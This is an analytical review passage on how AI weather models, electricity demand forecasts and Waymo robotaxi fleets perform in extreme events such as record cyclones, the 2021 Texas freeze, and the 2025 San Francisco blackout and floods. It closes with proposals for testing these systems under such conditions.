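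The team chose the 20 storms because they became extreme, but that cannot explain this gap, since every version of the model was tested on the same storms. The control rules out the smaller amount of data as the cause. Standard tests would not have revealed the problem, because all versions were about equally accurate on global weather, weaker cyclones and the paths of strong cyclones.

The model could learn from strong storms in another ocean. When the researchers removed strong cyclones only from the western Pacific, the model still forecast that Category 5 storms there would intensify, and it matched the fully trained version on 3 of the 13. Deep low-pressure storms outside the tropics did not help, probably because they draw energy from a different physical process. To be useful, a precedent apparently has to involve the same mechanism as the new event, not just equally extreme values.

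A follow-up, *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation*, examined the rain that flooded Dubai in 2024. According to Messori and colleagues, GraphCast and the European centre's own learned model, AIFS, predicted the rain up to eight days ahead, even though it was about twice the regional maximum in the training data. The follow-up attributes this success to similar storms elsewhere in the data.

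FourCastNet is an early model that produces single forecasts, and Sun and colleagues chose it partly because it takes little compute to train. They expected newer models to share the weakness because they learn in a similar way. Wessel and colleagues suggest the same kind of experiment to find out how much forecasts of extremes depend on similar events in the training data. No one has yet run it on a current ensemble, so Sun and colleagues' expectation is plausible but untested.

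### Cyclone paths and cyclone strength

Learned models in ordinary use have been trained on strong cyclones, and they now forecast cyclone paths very well. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard et al., 2026) tested learned ensembles on 178 cyclones. For about 90% of the 41 storms from 2025 whose predicted positions could be compared in detail, WeatherNext 2 (called FGN in the paper) gave the true path more probability than the European ensemble did. It also located the strongest winds better, but it underestimated their speed in the first days of the forecast, while the European ensemble's peak winds stayed within 10% of the reference on average.

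That weakness may come from the training data rather than from any difficulty with extremes as such. ERA5's grid is too coarse to show a cyclone's narrow ring of strongest winds, so a model that reproduces ERA5 perfectly will still underestimate those winds. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* (Alet, Andersson and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind system that also trains on a database of nearly 5,000 observed cyclones, with expert estimates of each storm's wind speeds.

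On storms from 2023 and 2024, the new system's five-day position forecasts were off by an average of 230 km, compared with 370 km for the European ensemble. It also predicted wind speed more accurately than a high-resolution American hurricane model, with clear gains from half a day to just over three days ahead. Rapid intensification, a rise in wind speed of at least 30 knots within 24 hours, remained difficult to predict. The researchers measured success as correct warnings divided by the sum of correct warnings, misses and false alarms. The new system raised this score from just under 0.3 to 0.5, which still means one miss or false alarm for every correct warning.

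Forecasters gain most by combining AI and conventional models, because the two tend to make different errors. When Alet and colleagues added their AI system to the averages that the US National Hurricane Center uses as guidance, errors fell by 28% for storm paths and 6% for wind speed. The existing average of conventional models predicted wind speed at long lead times better than the AI system alone.

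The center's forecasters received the system's experimental forecasts during the 2025 Atlantic season and have begun using them to prepare their official forecasts. But good average performance over three seasons is weak evidence of how well the system would forecast a storm stronger than any in its training data.

### What remains disputed

The reviewed literature and the latest results disagree on whether AI or physics-based models better forecast record-breaking weather. In November 2026, Messori and colleagues examined 73 peer-reviewed papers and concluded that physics-based models generally remain better at very intense events and at records. Their formal search excluded preprints, which left out the October studies. Only a handful of the 73 papers dealt with records, and almost all of those tested single forecasts, so the conclusion about records applies mainly to an older type of AI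 forecast. Messori and colleagues write that they would not be surprised by further gains. For record heat, the better evidence now favors the newer ensembles, although it comes largely from a single year.

Learned models often place a storm correctly but underestimate its strongest gusts and smooth out its sharpest edges. In December 2022, a cold front crossed the US High Plains and temperatures fell by more than 34°C in 12 hours. Three to four days ahead, learned models predicted the front's timing and position better than operational physics-based models, which moved it too slowly, but the learned models did not reproduce the sudden temperature drop. To protect its lines, a power company needs to know both when the front will arrive and how severe it will be.

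The evidence is thinnest for extreme rain. Zhang and colleagues left it out because ERA5's rainfall data have large regional errors, and the October studies did not test it either. Most of the remaining evidence comes from case studies, which can mislead. The success in Dubai contrasts with mixed results for the July 2021 rain in the Chinese province of Henan, which broke the national hourly record. GraphCast predicted the location of that rain better than HRES several days ahead but underestimated the total, even in forecasts that started as the rain began. Two studies of the February 2021 Texas freeze also differ on whether learned models did better than physics-based ones.

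None of these tests goes far beyond experience. Most of the new records in the global comparisons exceeded the old ones by a modest margin, and many probably had precedents elsewhere in the training data. Adding simulated extremes to the training data might help, but Messori and colleagues describe that approach as largely untested. Someone preparing for an unprecedented event can check whether the training data contain an event of similar strength and mechanism anywhere in the world. If they don't, the experiment with the withheld storms is the most relevant evidence, and it supports continuing to run a physics-based forecast alongside the learned one.

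The choice of forecast should also depend on the consequences of errors. Messori and colleagues describe a study of warnings for extreme temperature and wind in which HRES was worth more to users when protection was cheap compared with the potential loss, because it caught more events. AIFS was worth more when protection was expensive, because it raised fewer false alarms. Opening a cooling centre costs little compared with the deaths it may prevent, so a city might reasonably open one when either forecast warns of record heat. It might delay a costly evacuation until both forecasts agree, provided that enough time remains to get people out.

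## Testing electricity forecasts in grid emergencies

Grid operators have to keep supply equal to demand at every moment. They forecast demand up to a week ahead to decide which power stations to start, and months ahead to decide how much capacity to have ready. They also forecast wind and solar output, because other plants must meet the remaining demand. Traders and plant owners forecast prices.

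A learned demand model usually estimates demand from the forecast temperature, the time and the date, based on how much electricity people used in similar past hours. *Winterization of Texan power system infrastructure is profitable but risky* (2021) uses a very simple one, a linear regression on temperature and season that was fitted to Texas winters from 2018 to 2020 and then applied to 2021. Wind and solar models estimate output from forecast weather in much the same way. Prices are harder to predict in a crisis because they normally follow the running cost of the most expensive plant needed, but in a shortage they can jump to a legal cap, and few past hours show how that happens.

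### Why a shortfall costs more than a surplus

If the demand forecast is too high, the operator pays for a plant it doesn't need. If it is too low and the reserves run out, the operator has to cut customers off. An operator that wants the lowest expected cost should plan for a demand level that will be exceeded with probability

*c*(surplus) ÷ [*c*(surplus) + *c*(shortfall)]

where each *c* is the cost of being wrong by one megawatt-hour in that direction. As with the thresholds for acting on a warning, a cost ratio of 99 to 1 gives a probability of 1%. A forecast of average demand is then the wrong number to plan with, however accurate it is.

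The Texas freeze of February 2021 gives a rough idea of how the cost of a megawatt-hour cut compares with the cost of an unneeded one. The main official account is *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas* (2021), by the US energy regulator, FERC, and NERC, which sets grid reliability standards. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs most of the state's grid, cut off up to 20,000 megawatts (MW) of demand over about 70 hours, or at most 1.4 million megawatt-hours. Analysts at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas put the economic loss at $80–130 billion, or at least $57,000 per megawatt-hour cut. Fallen power lines caused some of that loss, but an unneeded megawatt-hour typically costs only tens of dollars in fuel. Larger precautions cost more. MISO, a grid operator whose territory includes parts of the South, paid over $5.1 million to postpone maintenance on one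 nuclear unit before the storm.

### From a weather error to a shortage

Suppose a model has learned that demand rises by 1,500 MW for each degree Celsius below freezing. If the weather forecast is 3 degrees too warm, the demand forecast will be 4,500 MW too low. An operator with 3,000 MW in reserve is then 1,500 MW short, unless another plant can start in time.

The model can also be wrong when the temperature forecast is right, because it extrapolates the slope of demand from mild winters. In deep cold, many electric heating systems switch on backup resistance heaters, which use far more power. If demand actually rises by 2,000 MW for each degree the temperature drops, the model's forecast is 5,000 MW too low at 10 degrees below freezing. Texas is especially exposed because its buildings lose heat quickly. Homes and businesses made up 83% of the daily peak load served during the storm,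 compared with 50–74% outside February, according to *Assessing the Potential for Building Sector Retrofits to Mitigate ERCOT Electricity Shortfalls* (2024).

Cold weather that raises demand for electricity can also stop power stations, reducing supply. An operator that tests its demand and supply forecasts separately may find both acceptable and still be unprepared for an hour when both are wrong.

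### The Texas freeze of February 2021

ERCOT's meteorologist began warning staff on 28 January that mid-February could be as cold as the 2011 freeze, which had also led to blackouts. The table shows how far forecasts of peak demand for 15 February were from the estimated peak in ERCOT and in MISO's southern region.

| Forecast made | ERCOT | MISO South |
|---|---|---|
| 5 days ahead | −8.95% | −17.87% |
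| 4 days ahead | −4.60% | −15.16% |
| 3 days ahead | −4.12% | −12.54% |
| 2 days ahead | −0.36% | −5.68% |
| 1 day ahead | −0.05% | −1.17% |

Every forecast was too low, which is the dangerous direction. ERCOT's forecast was about 6,900 MW too low five days ahead, but only about 40 MW too low a day ahead. The day-ahead figure deserves some caution because the peak of 76,819 MW is an estimate. ERCOT began cutting customers off at 1:20 that morning, so nobody could measure what demand would otherwise have been. If the estimate came from models like those behind the forecast, that similarity would explain some of the agreement.

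The loss of supply was far larger, averaging 34,000 MW of expected capacity for more than two days from the morning of 15 February. Even if an earlier warning had let ERCOT meet all the demand that the five-day forecast missed, that would have covered only about a third of the 20,000 MW it had to cut. The forecast was nearly right two days ahead, and ERCOT had already cancelled planned maintenance at 53 generating units, so errors in the daily demand forecasts probably explain much less than a third of the cuts.

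Across Texas and its neighbours, freezing caused 44.2% of the generating-unit failures, and fuel problems, mostly natural gas shortages, caused 31.4%. Another 21% were mechanical or electrical faults, which became more common as the temperature fell. For ERCOT alone, T&D World's *ERCOT files preliminary report with Texas regulators on February extreme weather event* reports that unavailable capacity peaked at 51,173 MW on 16 February. ERCOT attributed 54% of this to weather, 15% to existing outages, 14% to equipment and 12% to fuel. In both counts, cold plants and fuel supply matter much more than the daily demand forecast.

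Forecasting did fail in two other ways. One was the seasonal forecast. ERCOT's estimate for an extreme winter, meant to have only a 10% chance of being exceeded, was 14.3% too low. FERC and NERC blame the historical sample, which contained many mild winters and very few cold ones. Neighbouring operators used cruder methods. SPP, to the north, added 5% to its typical-winter forecast, and MISO based its winter uncertainty on summer peaks. A learned model trained on the same winters would have had the same gap in its data, but the existing methods did not handle extremes well either.

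The supply forecast also failed. ERCOT's winter assessment assumed 7,070 MW of wind power at the peak, with a pessimistic case of 1,791 MW. During the three days of blackouts, wind output averaged 3,100 MW and at one point fell to about 500 MW, partly because of ice on the blades. *Wind Farm Icing Loss Forecast Pertinent to Winter Extremes* (2021) compares modelled output for 143 Texas wind farms with and without icing, and the gap reaches 13,176 MW on the morning of 14 February. Both outputs are modelled rather than measured, but they show how a forecast with the right wind speed could still have greatly overestimated power output.

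Even a perfect temperature forecast would not have identified most of the plants that froze. Of the freeze-related outages, 81% occurred at temperatures above the plant's stated design minimum, so a model that relied on those minimums would have predicted that the plants would keep running. Wind and freezing rain can disable equipment at temperatures it would otherwise tolerate, and some plants had no winter plan.

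### How AI weather models handled the freeze

*Validating Deep-Learning Weather Forecast Models on Recent High-Impact Extreme Events* (Pasche, Wider and colleagues, 2024) compared three AI weather models with the physics-based HRES on the same storm. Near College Station, Texas, GraphCast and Pangu-Weather predicted wind chill with substantially smaller errors than HRES. FourCastNet did worst and was sometimes off by more than 40°C at long lead times. But all four models' forecasts for the coldest morning were too warm across Texas, so a grid operator using any of them would have tended to underestimate demand.

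*Evaluating the Predictability of Selected Weather Extremes with Aurora* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested a different learned model, Microsoft's Aurora. According to the review by Messori and colleagues, Aurora matched the American physics-based model GFS on the Texas freeze when forecasting one day ahead, but did worse than GFS at seven days. The strength of GFS can't explain the disagreement with the HRES result, because HRES is generally considered the best physics-based forecast. But the two tests used different learned models and different measures of success, and with only one storm, either result could be partly luck.

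Tests on more cold spells suggest that the weakness is real at longer lead times. In *Extreme Weather Bench* (2026), every AI model tested struggled to predict the lowest temperatures of major freezes well in advance, which was not true of heatwaves. The warm bias of the European centre's AIFS shrank fastest as the event approached. Messori and colleagues also describe a study of forecasts for the western United States more than two weeks ahead. Learned models beat physics-based ones on average but made most of their worst forecasts during cold waves, which the physics-based models predicted reasonably well. The better average would therefore be a poor reason for the operator of a grid with a lot of electric heating to switch to learned models.

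Newer designs may reduce the problem. *Xaurora* (2026) turns Aurora into an ensemble and gives more reliable probabilities for hot and cold extremes than a single-forecast version. The ensemble's forecasts are too similar to each other at short lead times, which makes it overconfident, but a statistical correction helps substantially, especially for cold extremes.

The ranking can be the opposite in a heatwave. Pasche and colleagues found that in the June 2021 heatwave in the Pacific Northwest, HRES had smaller errors than the learned models up to six and a half days ahead, although the learned models did better in an ordinary summer. None of these comparisons converts the temperature errors into megawatts, so they cannot show which model would have given an operator the better demand forecast.

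### Demand in the 2020 lockdowns

The 2020 lockdowns tested forecasts in a different way. Temperatures stayed within the usual range, but offices and factories closed, so demand at a given temperature and hour was different from before. A better weather forecast would not have helped, because the relation between inputs and outcomes had changed.

*Adaptive Methods for Short-Term Electricity Load Forecasting During COVID-19 Lockdown in France* (2020) tested two ways of updating a generalised additive model, which forecasts demand by adding up separate curves for the effects of temperature, time of day and other inputs. The first method used a Kalman filter, which adjusts the weight of each effect after every new observation. The second, fine-tuning, continued training the old model on lockdown data, either from France or from a similar country that had locked down earlier. Both methods brought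 accuracy close to its level before the pandemic.

Suppose a model predicts 60 gigawatts (GW) of demand, but demand has dropped to 51 GW. A fixed model will be 9 GW too high every day. If an adaptive model corrects half its remaining error each day, the error falls to 4.5, 2.3, 1.1 and then 0.6 GW over four days. Correcting more of the error each day would speed up recovery, but it would also make the model adjust too much to random fluctuations on ordinary days. If people in both countries respond similarly, data from a country that locked down earlier could help from the first day, before the adaptive model has local lockdown data to learn from.

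Adaptation suited the lockdown because the new pattern lasted for weeks and the first errors mostly led to planning too much supply, which is less harmful than planning too little. It would have helped much less in Texas, where the worst hours came within a day of the record cold. It could even have done harm, because once ERCOT began cutting customers off, meters recorded the electricity served rather than the electricity people wanted. A model updated on those readings would have learned that extreme cold reduces demand.

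Data centres also make past demand a less reliable guide to future demand. A large one can add hundreds of megawatts when it opens, on a date that can't be predicted from weather records, and its later use depends on its owner's business. In an emergency it may switch to its own generators, suddenly removing a large block of demand from the grid. Adaptive models can follow gradual growth, but to forecast sudden changes an operator needs connection dates and emergency plans from the owners. Few public tests have measured how well learned forecasts handle such loads during an emergency.

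### What a fair test requires

The most informative score is the error in the hours when the grid is closest to a shortage, which a yearly average hides. The tester should also record the sign of each error. A forecast that alternates between 3% too high and 3% too low has the same average absolute error as one that is always 3% too low, but only the second leaves the operator short every time. For hours with blackouts, the tester should compare the forecast with a range of estimates of what demand would have been without them, never with the load actually served.

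A test must use only the inputs that were available when the forecast would have been made. If a demand model receives the temperatures later recorded, the test leaves out the error in the weather forecast, which may be the largest error. The same rule applies to testing weather models. Pasche and colleagues started the learned models from the ERA5 reconstruction, which no forecaster has at the moment of prediction. For some start times, ERA5 included observations made up to nine hours after the start, compared with three hours for HRES. The researchers cite evidence that this makes little difference at long lead times, but their results still don't show what forecasts an operator would have received in February 2021.

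A new forecasting model should be compared with what the grid operator already does, including its staff's judgement, because beating a plain regression does not show that the model would beat the operator's staff and their tools. In the week before the storm, ERCOT stopped relying on a single model for each day and used different models for different hours. SPP's uncertainty team warned that its own forecasts might be too low.

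### Forecasting and control

Grid operators have used learned demand forecasts for decades, and weather services now issue forecasts from AI models. But researchers have mostly used simulations to test learned controllers that decide which lines to open or which customers to disconnect.

Human operators ordered the blackouts in Texas, with automatic relays as a backup that followed fixed rules. If the grid's frequency, normally 60 hertz, dropped to 59.3, relays would disconnect 5% of demand, then another 10% at 58.9 and another 10% at 58.5. Other relays protected the power stations. When the frequency fell too low that night, operators had nine minutes to restore it before these relays disconnected about 17,000 MW of generation, which could have blacked out the whole grid. Operators restored the frequency in a little more than four minutes.

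A faster controller might have gained some time, but it would have needed information that the operators lacked. None of the gas producers that FERC and NERC sampled had registered their sites as critical, so the blackouts cut power to some of the facilities that fuelled the power stations. One producer had enrolled sites in a scheme under which customers disconnect in an emergency. Power losses, from storm damage and deliberate cuts together, caused 23.5% of the fall in gas production. They made the crisis worse but did not start it, since 60% of the gas-fired units with fuel problems had them before ERCOT began cutting power.

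Feedback between the grid and the gas network makes a controller harder to test than a forecast. A tester can score a new demand forecast against records from February 2021, because the forecast would not have changed the weather. But a controller that disconnected different customers would have changed how much gas reached the power stations hours later, and a tester cannot work out from the records by how much. Testing a controller therefore requires a simulator that includes both the grid and the gas network.

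## Testing robotaxi services in blackouts, floods and emergency scenes

Robotaxis, like grid controllers, change the conditions they operate in, because a car that stops at a junction holds up everyone behind it. They also depend on more than driving software. Waymo, the Alphabet company that ran the cars in all the incidents below, needs remote staff to respond to requests from its cars, a mobile network to carry those requests, depots to charge the cars, and a hotline for police and firefighters. A crisis can disable any of these while the software works as designed, so a tester has to examine the whole service.

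### The San Francisco blackout of December 2025

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. California's utilities commission, which regulates passenger services, asked what had happened to the robotaxis. Waymo (2026) replied in January. The city's transportation agency gave the city's account in February in *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which it prepared with the police, fire and emergency management departments.

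| Time | What happened | Account |
|---|---|---|
| 12:00 | Some traffic lights are already dark, and the cars cross them without notable trouble | Waymo |
| 2:20 | Firefighters reach the substation, find a robotaxi blocking traffic and have to move it | SFMTA |
| About 3:00 | Waymo starts recalling cars because its own facilities have lost power | Waymo |
| About 3:00 | Emergency dispatchers start calling Waymo's hotline | SFMTA |
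| About 5:00 | Cars' requests for help rise far above the usual number, and replies slow down | Waymo |
| 5:14 | An ambulance sets out and meets a disabled robotaxi, which delays it by 40 minutes | SFMTA |
| 5:32 | A building is on fire, and the city tells robotaxi companies to avoid the area | SFMTA |
| 5:43 | A dispatcher asks Waymo to remove a car blocking a fire crew, and is still on hold at 5:53 | SFMTA |
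| 5:55 | Waymo suspends its ride service | Waymo |
| 6:00–8:00 | The city receives more reports of robotaxi problems than at any other time that day | SFMTA |

The cars could handle dark traffic lights. Their software treats each one as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and then take turns. Waymo reported in a blog post soon afterwards, *Autonomously navigating the real world*, that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But when the software is uncertain, the car may request confirmation from a remote worker that it can go, and it waits until someone answers. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution in its early days, and they had worked in smaller outages.

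At some point between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that count as needing outside help under the commission's definition. In over 96% of these, the car eventually drove on by itself, and in the rest someone had to fetch it. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, counts at least 63 retrievals. It also refers to over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but that seems to be the number of stops, about two per car.

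These figures do not give a failure rate for dark signals. Some of the 1,593 stops happened away from them, such as in ordinary congestion, and a car that waited ten minutes for an answer could still count as a successful crossing. A two-minute stop also affects the 96% as much as one that lasts most of an hour. When city supervisors asked in March 2026 how long the cars had obstructed traffic, Waymo declined to tell them. Besides the ambulance, the city's records include a public transport vehicle that a robotaxi held up for 41 minutes.

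The hotline failed as well. Dispatchers called it 31 times and spent 2 hours and 36 minutes on those calls, mostly on hold. One dispatcher was on the line for 53 minutes. Meanwhile, the public was making about 40% more emergency calls than on an average day. The hotline had also failed on 8 June 2025, another day when the city had activated its emergency centre. Dispatchers called it five times then without getting an effective response.

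### Where the two accounts differ

Waymo reported no notable problems at dark signals in the first hours, but firefighters had moved a car by 2:20 and dispatchers were calling from about 3:00. Both accounts can be true, because the service may have looked normal across hundreds of cars even while one of them stood in front of a fire engine. Waymo also knew of two cars that emergency workers had moved by hand, but the city counted at least four.

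The disruption continued after the suspension at 5:55. Reports to the city peaked over the next two hours, and dispatchers kept calling the hotline until about 8:00. A suspension stops new rides, but the cars still have to park or drive back to a depot, and many were already stuck.

The city identified 42 separate robotaxi incidents that day, compared with six on the previous Saturday. The size of the increase is uncertain because busy staff had little time to record incidents, which would lower the count, but people stuck in a blackout may also have been more likely to complain. SFMTA acknowledged that it could not fully separate the effects of the outage from the effects of the cars. The three cases in which a robotaxi obstructed firefighters or an ambulance are stronger evidence because they come from dispatch records with times and places.

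### How requests for help can stop a fleet

A simple model shows how a robotaxi service can run normally all morning and stall by evening. Suppose there are 800 cars on the road and the remote staff can clear 600 requests for help an hour. If each car sends one request every two hours, the staff receive 400 an hour and keep up easily.

Now suppose a blackout makes each moving car ask once every half hour. If all 800 cars kept moving, they would send 1,600 requests an hour. But a waiting car sends no new requests, so the number of moving cars falls until the requests match what the staff can clear. That happens with 300 cars moving, because 300 cars asking twice an hour send 600 requests. The other 500 are waiting. In general, once the staff are overloaded,

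cars waiting = cars on the road − (requests cleared per hour ÷ requests per moving car per hour)

and the average wait is the number of cars waiting divided by the number of requests cleared per hour.

| Each moving car asks | Cars moving | Cars waiting | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every 2 hours | Nearly all | Few | Short |
| Every hour | 600 | 200 | 20 minutes |
| Every 30 minutes | 300 | 500 | 50 minutes |
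| Every 15 minutes | 150 | 650 | 65 minutes |

The tipping point is one request per car every 80 minutes. A service can stay below that rate for years and build up a good record, but the record doesn't show how the fleet will behave above it.

The queue also grows fast. In the half-hour case, about 140 cars are waiting after 10 minutes and 420 after 55 minutes, which is roughly how long Waymo took to suspend its service after requests surged. Either doubling the staff or halving how often each car requests help would cut the eventual queue from 500 cars to 200. Adding cars without adding staff would not increase the number moving, because every extra car would end up in the queue.

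The numbers are invented, and outsiders cannot replace them with real ones because Waymo has not disclosed its ratio of remote staff to cars. The model also assumes a constant request rate, but in a real blackout, stalled cars create traffic jams, which may cause other cars to send requests. At the March hearing, Waymo said the surge in requests had also slowed its answers to the emergency hotline.

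Waymo now alerts staff when requests about dark signals rise suddenly, so they can act sooner. It can also mark a region as having a blackout, which gives the cars more context and reduces the number of requests. Both changes make sense in the model, but Waymo did not report in its filing a test of either at the scale of the December blackout.

### A car that should have stopped

Cars in the blackout stopped too readily and for too long, but on 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo car in San Antonio, Texas, drove into floodwater on a road with a 40 mph speed limit. The car had detected that the water might be too deep to cross, but it slowed down instead of stopping. The radio station WDBO reported that a creek swept the car away and that crews recovered it four days later.

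The car detected the water but chose the wrong response, according to Waymo's own description of the defect in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), from the US road safety regulator, NHTSA. It may also have misjudged the depth. A shortage of remote staff was not the cause. Waymo recalled all 3,791 of the driving systems concerned.

On the day of the accident, Waymo restricted where and when its cars could drive, using weather controls and map changes to keep them away from fast roads that might flood. This first remedy did not change how the cars responded to a flooded road. NHTSA noted in a letter dated 11 May, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), that the final remedy was still under development.

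A month after the restrictions began, another empty Waymo car got stuck on a flooded road in Atlanta. According to AJC (2026), the Atlanta newspaper, Waymo explained that the flooding had started before the National Weather Service issued an advisory, and said that such alerts were only one of its inputs. But a restriction that depends on anticipating a flood gives little protection against an unexpected one. Waymo did not answer the newspaper's question about floods with other causes, such as a burst water main.

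A passenger's experience in Atlanta suggests remote help did not solve the problem either. Her car got stuck in a flooded church car park, and a Waymo worker had to reverse it out. About 15 minutes later, she said, the car drove into a flooded road at normal speed. By 25 May, Waymo had suspended service in six cities, according to Semafor's *Waymo suspends services in six US cities after flooding* (2026).

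### San Francisco in July and November 2026

The next large disruption in San Francisco followed a planned event, the Fourth of July fireworks at the Golden Gate Bridge. Dozens of Waymo cars stalled in the traffic afterward, and crews had to tow several that ran out of charge. *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* (Popa, 2026) also reported that at least two cars drove over lit fireworks and that one of them caught fire. The flat batteries show why tests should include depots and charging. A car that can wait safely for 20 minutes may run out of charge if it has to wait for hours, and then it blocks the road and nobody can move it remotely.

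Flooding returned on 18 November. At about 10:20 a.m., a Waymo car stopped in front of water spouting from a manhole on Oak Street and blocked one of the few passable lanes. In *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street* (Barmann, 2026), a passenger elsewhere said his car had pulled over more than ten times in an hour and a half and that he could no longer reach support. *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service*, an entry in The Machine Record's public register of robot incidents, says that Waymo had tracked the approaching storm and reduced its fleet before it paused the service at around 11 a.m.

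These cars stopped at the water, which was probably safer for their passengers than driving in, but they blocked other traffic, as cars had in the blackout. Making cars more cautious about water will prevent some accidents like the one in San Antonio, but it will also cause more blocked streets unless the cars get better at judging depth or finding another route. Flood tests therefore need to check both whether a car enters the water and whether it blocks traffic, because a car that stops in the last open lane would pass a test that checks only the first.

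For the next storm, Waymo instead paused its Bay Area service in advance, from 4 a.m. on 23 November, before the expected rain and exceptionally high tides arrived. ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026) quoted the mayor's thanks for the decision. Withdrawing early avoids most of these failures but leaves passengers to find other transport. It also requires a forecast, which is not available for a substation fire or an earthquake.

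### Emergency scenes and the rules

Even on ordinary days, robotaxis have obstructed emergency workers. When a Waymo car is in the way, San Francisco's firefighters first try to direct it with hand signals. If that fails, they speak to the company through the car's external speaker and microphone. If a remote worker can't move the car, Waymo may release it to the firefighters, who drive it away. Each step takes people away from the emergency, and the last two require a working connection and an available Waymo employee.

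California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) recently barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, starting on 11 November 2026, a week before the flood in San Francisco. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that the main reason was the cars' repeated entry into active construction zones, not the blackout or the floods. In the most recent case, three cars entered a construction zone on Highway 101. Similar incidents in May had already led to restrictions and corrective action. The order has some bearing on emergencies because it also cites a car that seemed to try to get past highway patrol officers who were slowing or stopping traffic.

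Later in November, Waymo issued two more recalls, covering 4,488 vehicles (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). One was for cars that entered closed freeway lanes, and the other was for cars that did not stay stopped when police directed them by hand. In a blackout, police officers may direct traffic by hand at the busiest junctions. A car that treats such a junction as a four-way stop could drive off when an officer wants it to wait.

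A recall does not prove that the fault has been fixed. In November 2026, NHTSA began examining whether an earlier Waymo software update had stopped its cars from passing school buses with their warning lights flashing. According to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, most of the reported incidents happened after the date Waymo said the update was fully in place. After every such repair, a city should ask for a new test of the situation the repair was meant to address.

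At the March hearing, city officials told Waymo that they expected it to follow the communication rules in AB 1777, a California law that applies to emergency scenes, and to respect geofences, which are digital boundaries that keep cars out of an area. Response time also needs checking. During the fire on 20 December, eleven minutes after the city's first message to avoid the area, a dispatcher was asking Waymo to remove a car that completely blocked the street.

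San Francisco's SFMTA asked state regulators to go further and require each company to write an emergency plan, consult local agencies about it, test it in joint exercises and update it as the fleet grows. Each company would also have to tell cities where its cars stopped and for how long. Waymo argued that the blackout had raised no safety or reliability issue that the commission needed to address in its current rule-making, because the cars had recognised most dark signals and improvements were under way. That argument is weak because recognising the signals was never the main problem, and the city cannot check the improvements without data on how long the cars stood still.

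### The ordinary record and the human alternative

Waymo cites more than 100 million driverless miles and a record of improving road safety. That is enough driving to compare its rates of ordinary crashes and injuries with those of human drivers, but not its rate of deaths. Kalra and Paddock calculated that comparing deaths would take 275 million miles without a fatality.

A good crash record is also weak evidence of how well a robotaxi service will handle a blackout. If a parked car delays an ambulance, the delay appears in the fire department's dispatch records but not in the company's crash statistics. A decision-maker needs both sets of records to estimate the expected loss.

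Human drivers do badly in these conditions too. On 20 December, the city advised residents to stay at home because of bad traffic, and most of the extra emergency calls had nothing to do with robotaxis. During the November flood, firefighters rescued two people stuck in their cars in the water. But San Francisco has far more human drivers than robotaxis, so these incidents don't show which do worse per mile. Nobody seems to have counted how often human drivers block ambulances in a blackout or drive into floodwater of a given depth.

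The documented harm from robotaxis in these crises is mostly delay. No one was hurt in San Antonio, and the city did not report what happened to the patient waiting for the ambulance. If Waymo's cars prevent many injuries on ordinary days, that could outweigh a few evenings of blocked streets. The harm from delays could outweigh the benefit in a disaster with hundreds of urgent calls, or with a fleet several times larger.

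### Why a safe stop becomes unsafe for a fleet

Stopping is usually a good fallback for a single robotaxi that can't handle a situation, because other drivers go around it and a remote worker soon responds. Both depend on few other cars stopping at the same time.

Suppose a street has two lanes in one direction, and each lane has a 1% chance of being blocked by a stopped robotaxi. If the lanes are independent, the chance that both are blocked is 1 in 10,000. If ten times as many robotaxis stop, each lane has a 10% chance of being blocked, and the chance that both are blocked rises a hundredfold, to 1 in 100. The real effect may be worse, because cars running the same software tend to stop at the same junctions. Tow trucks and the company's field staff then have to get through the resulting traffic.

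Human drivers can also cause gridlock, but they do not all depend on the same remote support office for instructions. Most can see an ambulance, understand a shouted instruction and mount the kerb if necessary. If a robotaxi has to wait for help, it is better for it to leave the traffic lane first, and a test should treat a stop in a side street very differently from a stop in a junction.

### A test plan for an earthquake

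A major earthquake in San Francisco could cause all of these problems at once, without warning. The city expects gas leaks, fires and damage to the roads that emergency vehicles and evacuees would use. Power and mobile connections could both fail, and remote staff or depots in the region might be unavailable. The first stage of a test is to make each part of the service fail separately.

| Part | Fault to introduce | What to measure |
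|---|---|---|
| Car software | Dark signals, rubble, police hand signals, water from a burst main | Share of cars that neither enter the hazard nor block a lane |
| Remote staff | Four times the usual requests, with a third of the staff absent | Cars waiting, and the longest wait |
| Mobile network | No connection for an hour | Share of cars that leave the traffic lane without help |
| Depots | No power, and blocked entrances | Time until batteries run flat, and places to park |
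| Emergency hotline | 31 calls in the first hour | Longest time on hold, and time until the car moves |

Developers can test much of the car software in simulated scenes, but testing the items in the other rows requires people and equipment. The company can test its remote staff by replaying the requests from 20 December at higher rates. In the model above, losing a third of the staff during the blackout would leave 600 of the 800 cars waiting for an average of 90 minutes.

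The network test matters most because adding staff can't help a car without a connection. If each moving car needs an answer every half hour on average and never gets one, only about 14% of the fleet will still be moving after an hour. The cars therefore need a rule that works offline, such as parking out of traffic when no answer comes within a set time.

The second stage combines the faults, since a hotline that works on a quiet day may fail when the same staff are also answering requests from cars. The company and the city could start with a tabletop exercise, where the people who would make the decisions work through the scenario minute by minute. Dispatchers would ask the company to keep its cars out of an area, then to move specific cars. The record of the exercise should show who decided to suspend the service, what evidence they used and how long the decision took.

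A road exercise can reproduce the overload without blocking a city. Twenty cars on closed streets, with staff who clear only 15 requests an hour, have the same ratio of cars to staff capacity as the 800 cars in the model. Fire crews can then try to drive through. The testers should repeat the exercise with human taxi drivers to measure how quickly they clear a lane when a firefighter waves at them. Twenty cars are too few to create city-wide gridlock, so estimating it still requires a traffic simulation that uses the waiting times from the exercise.

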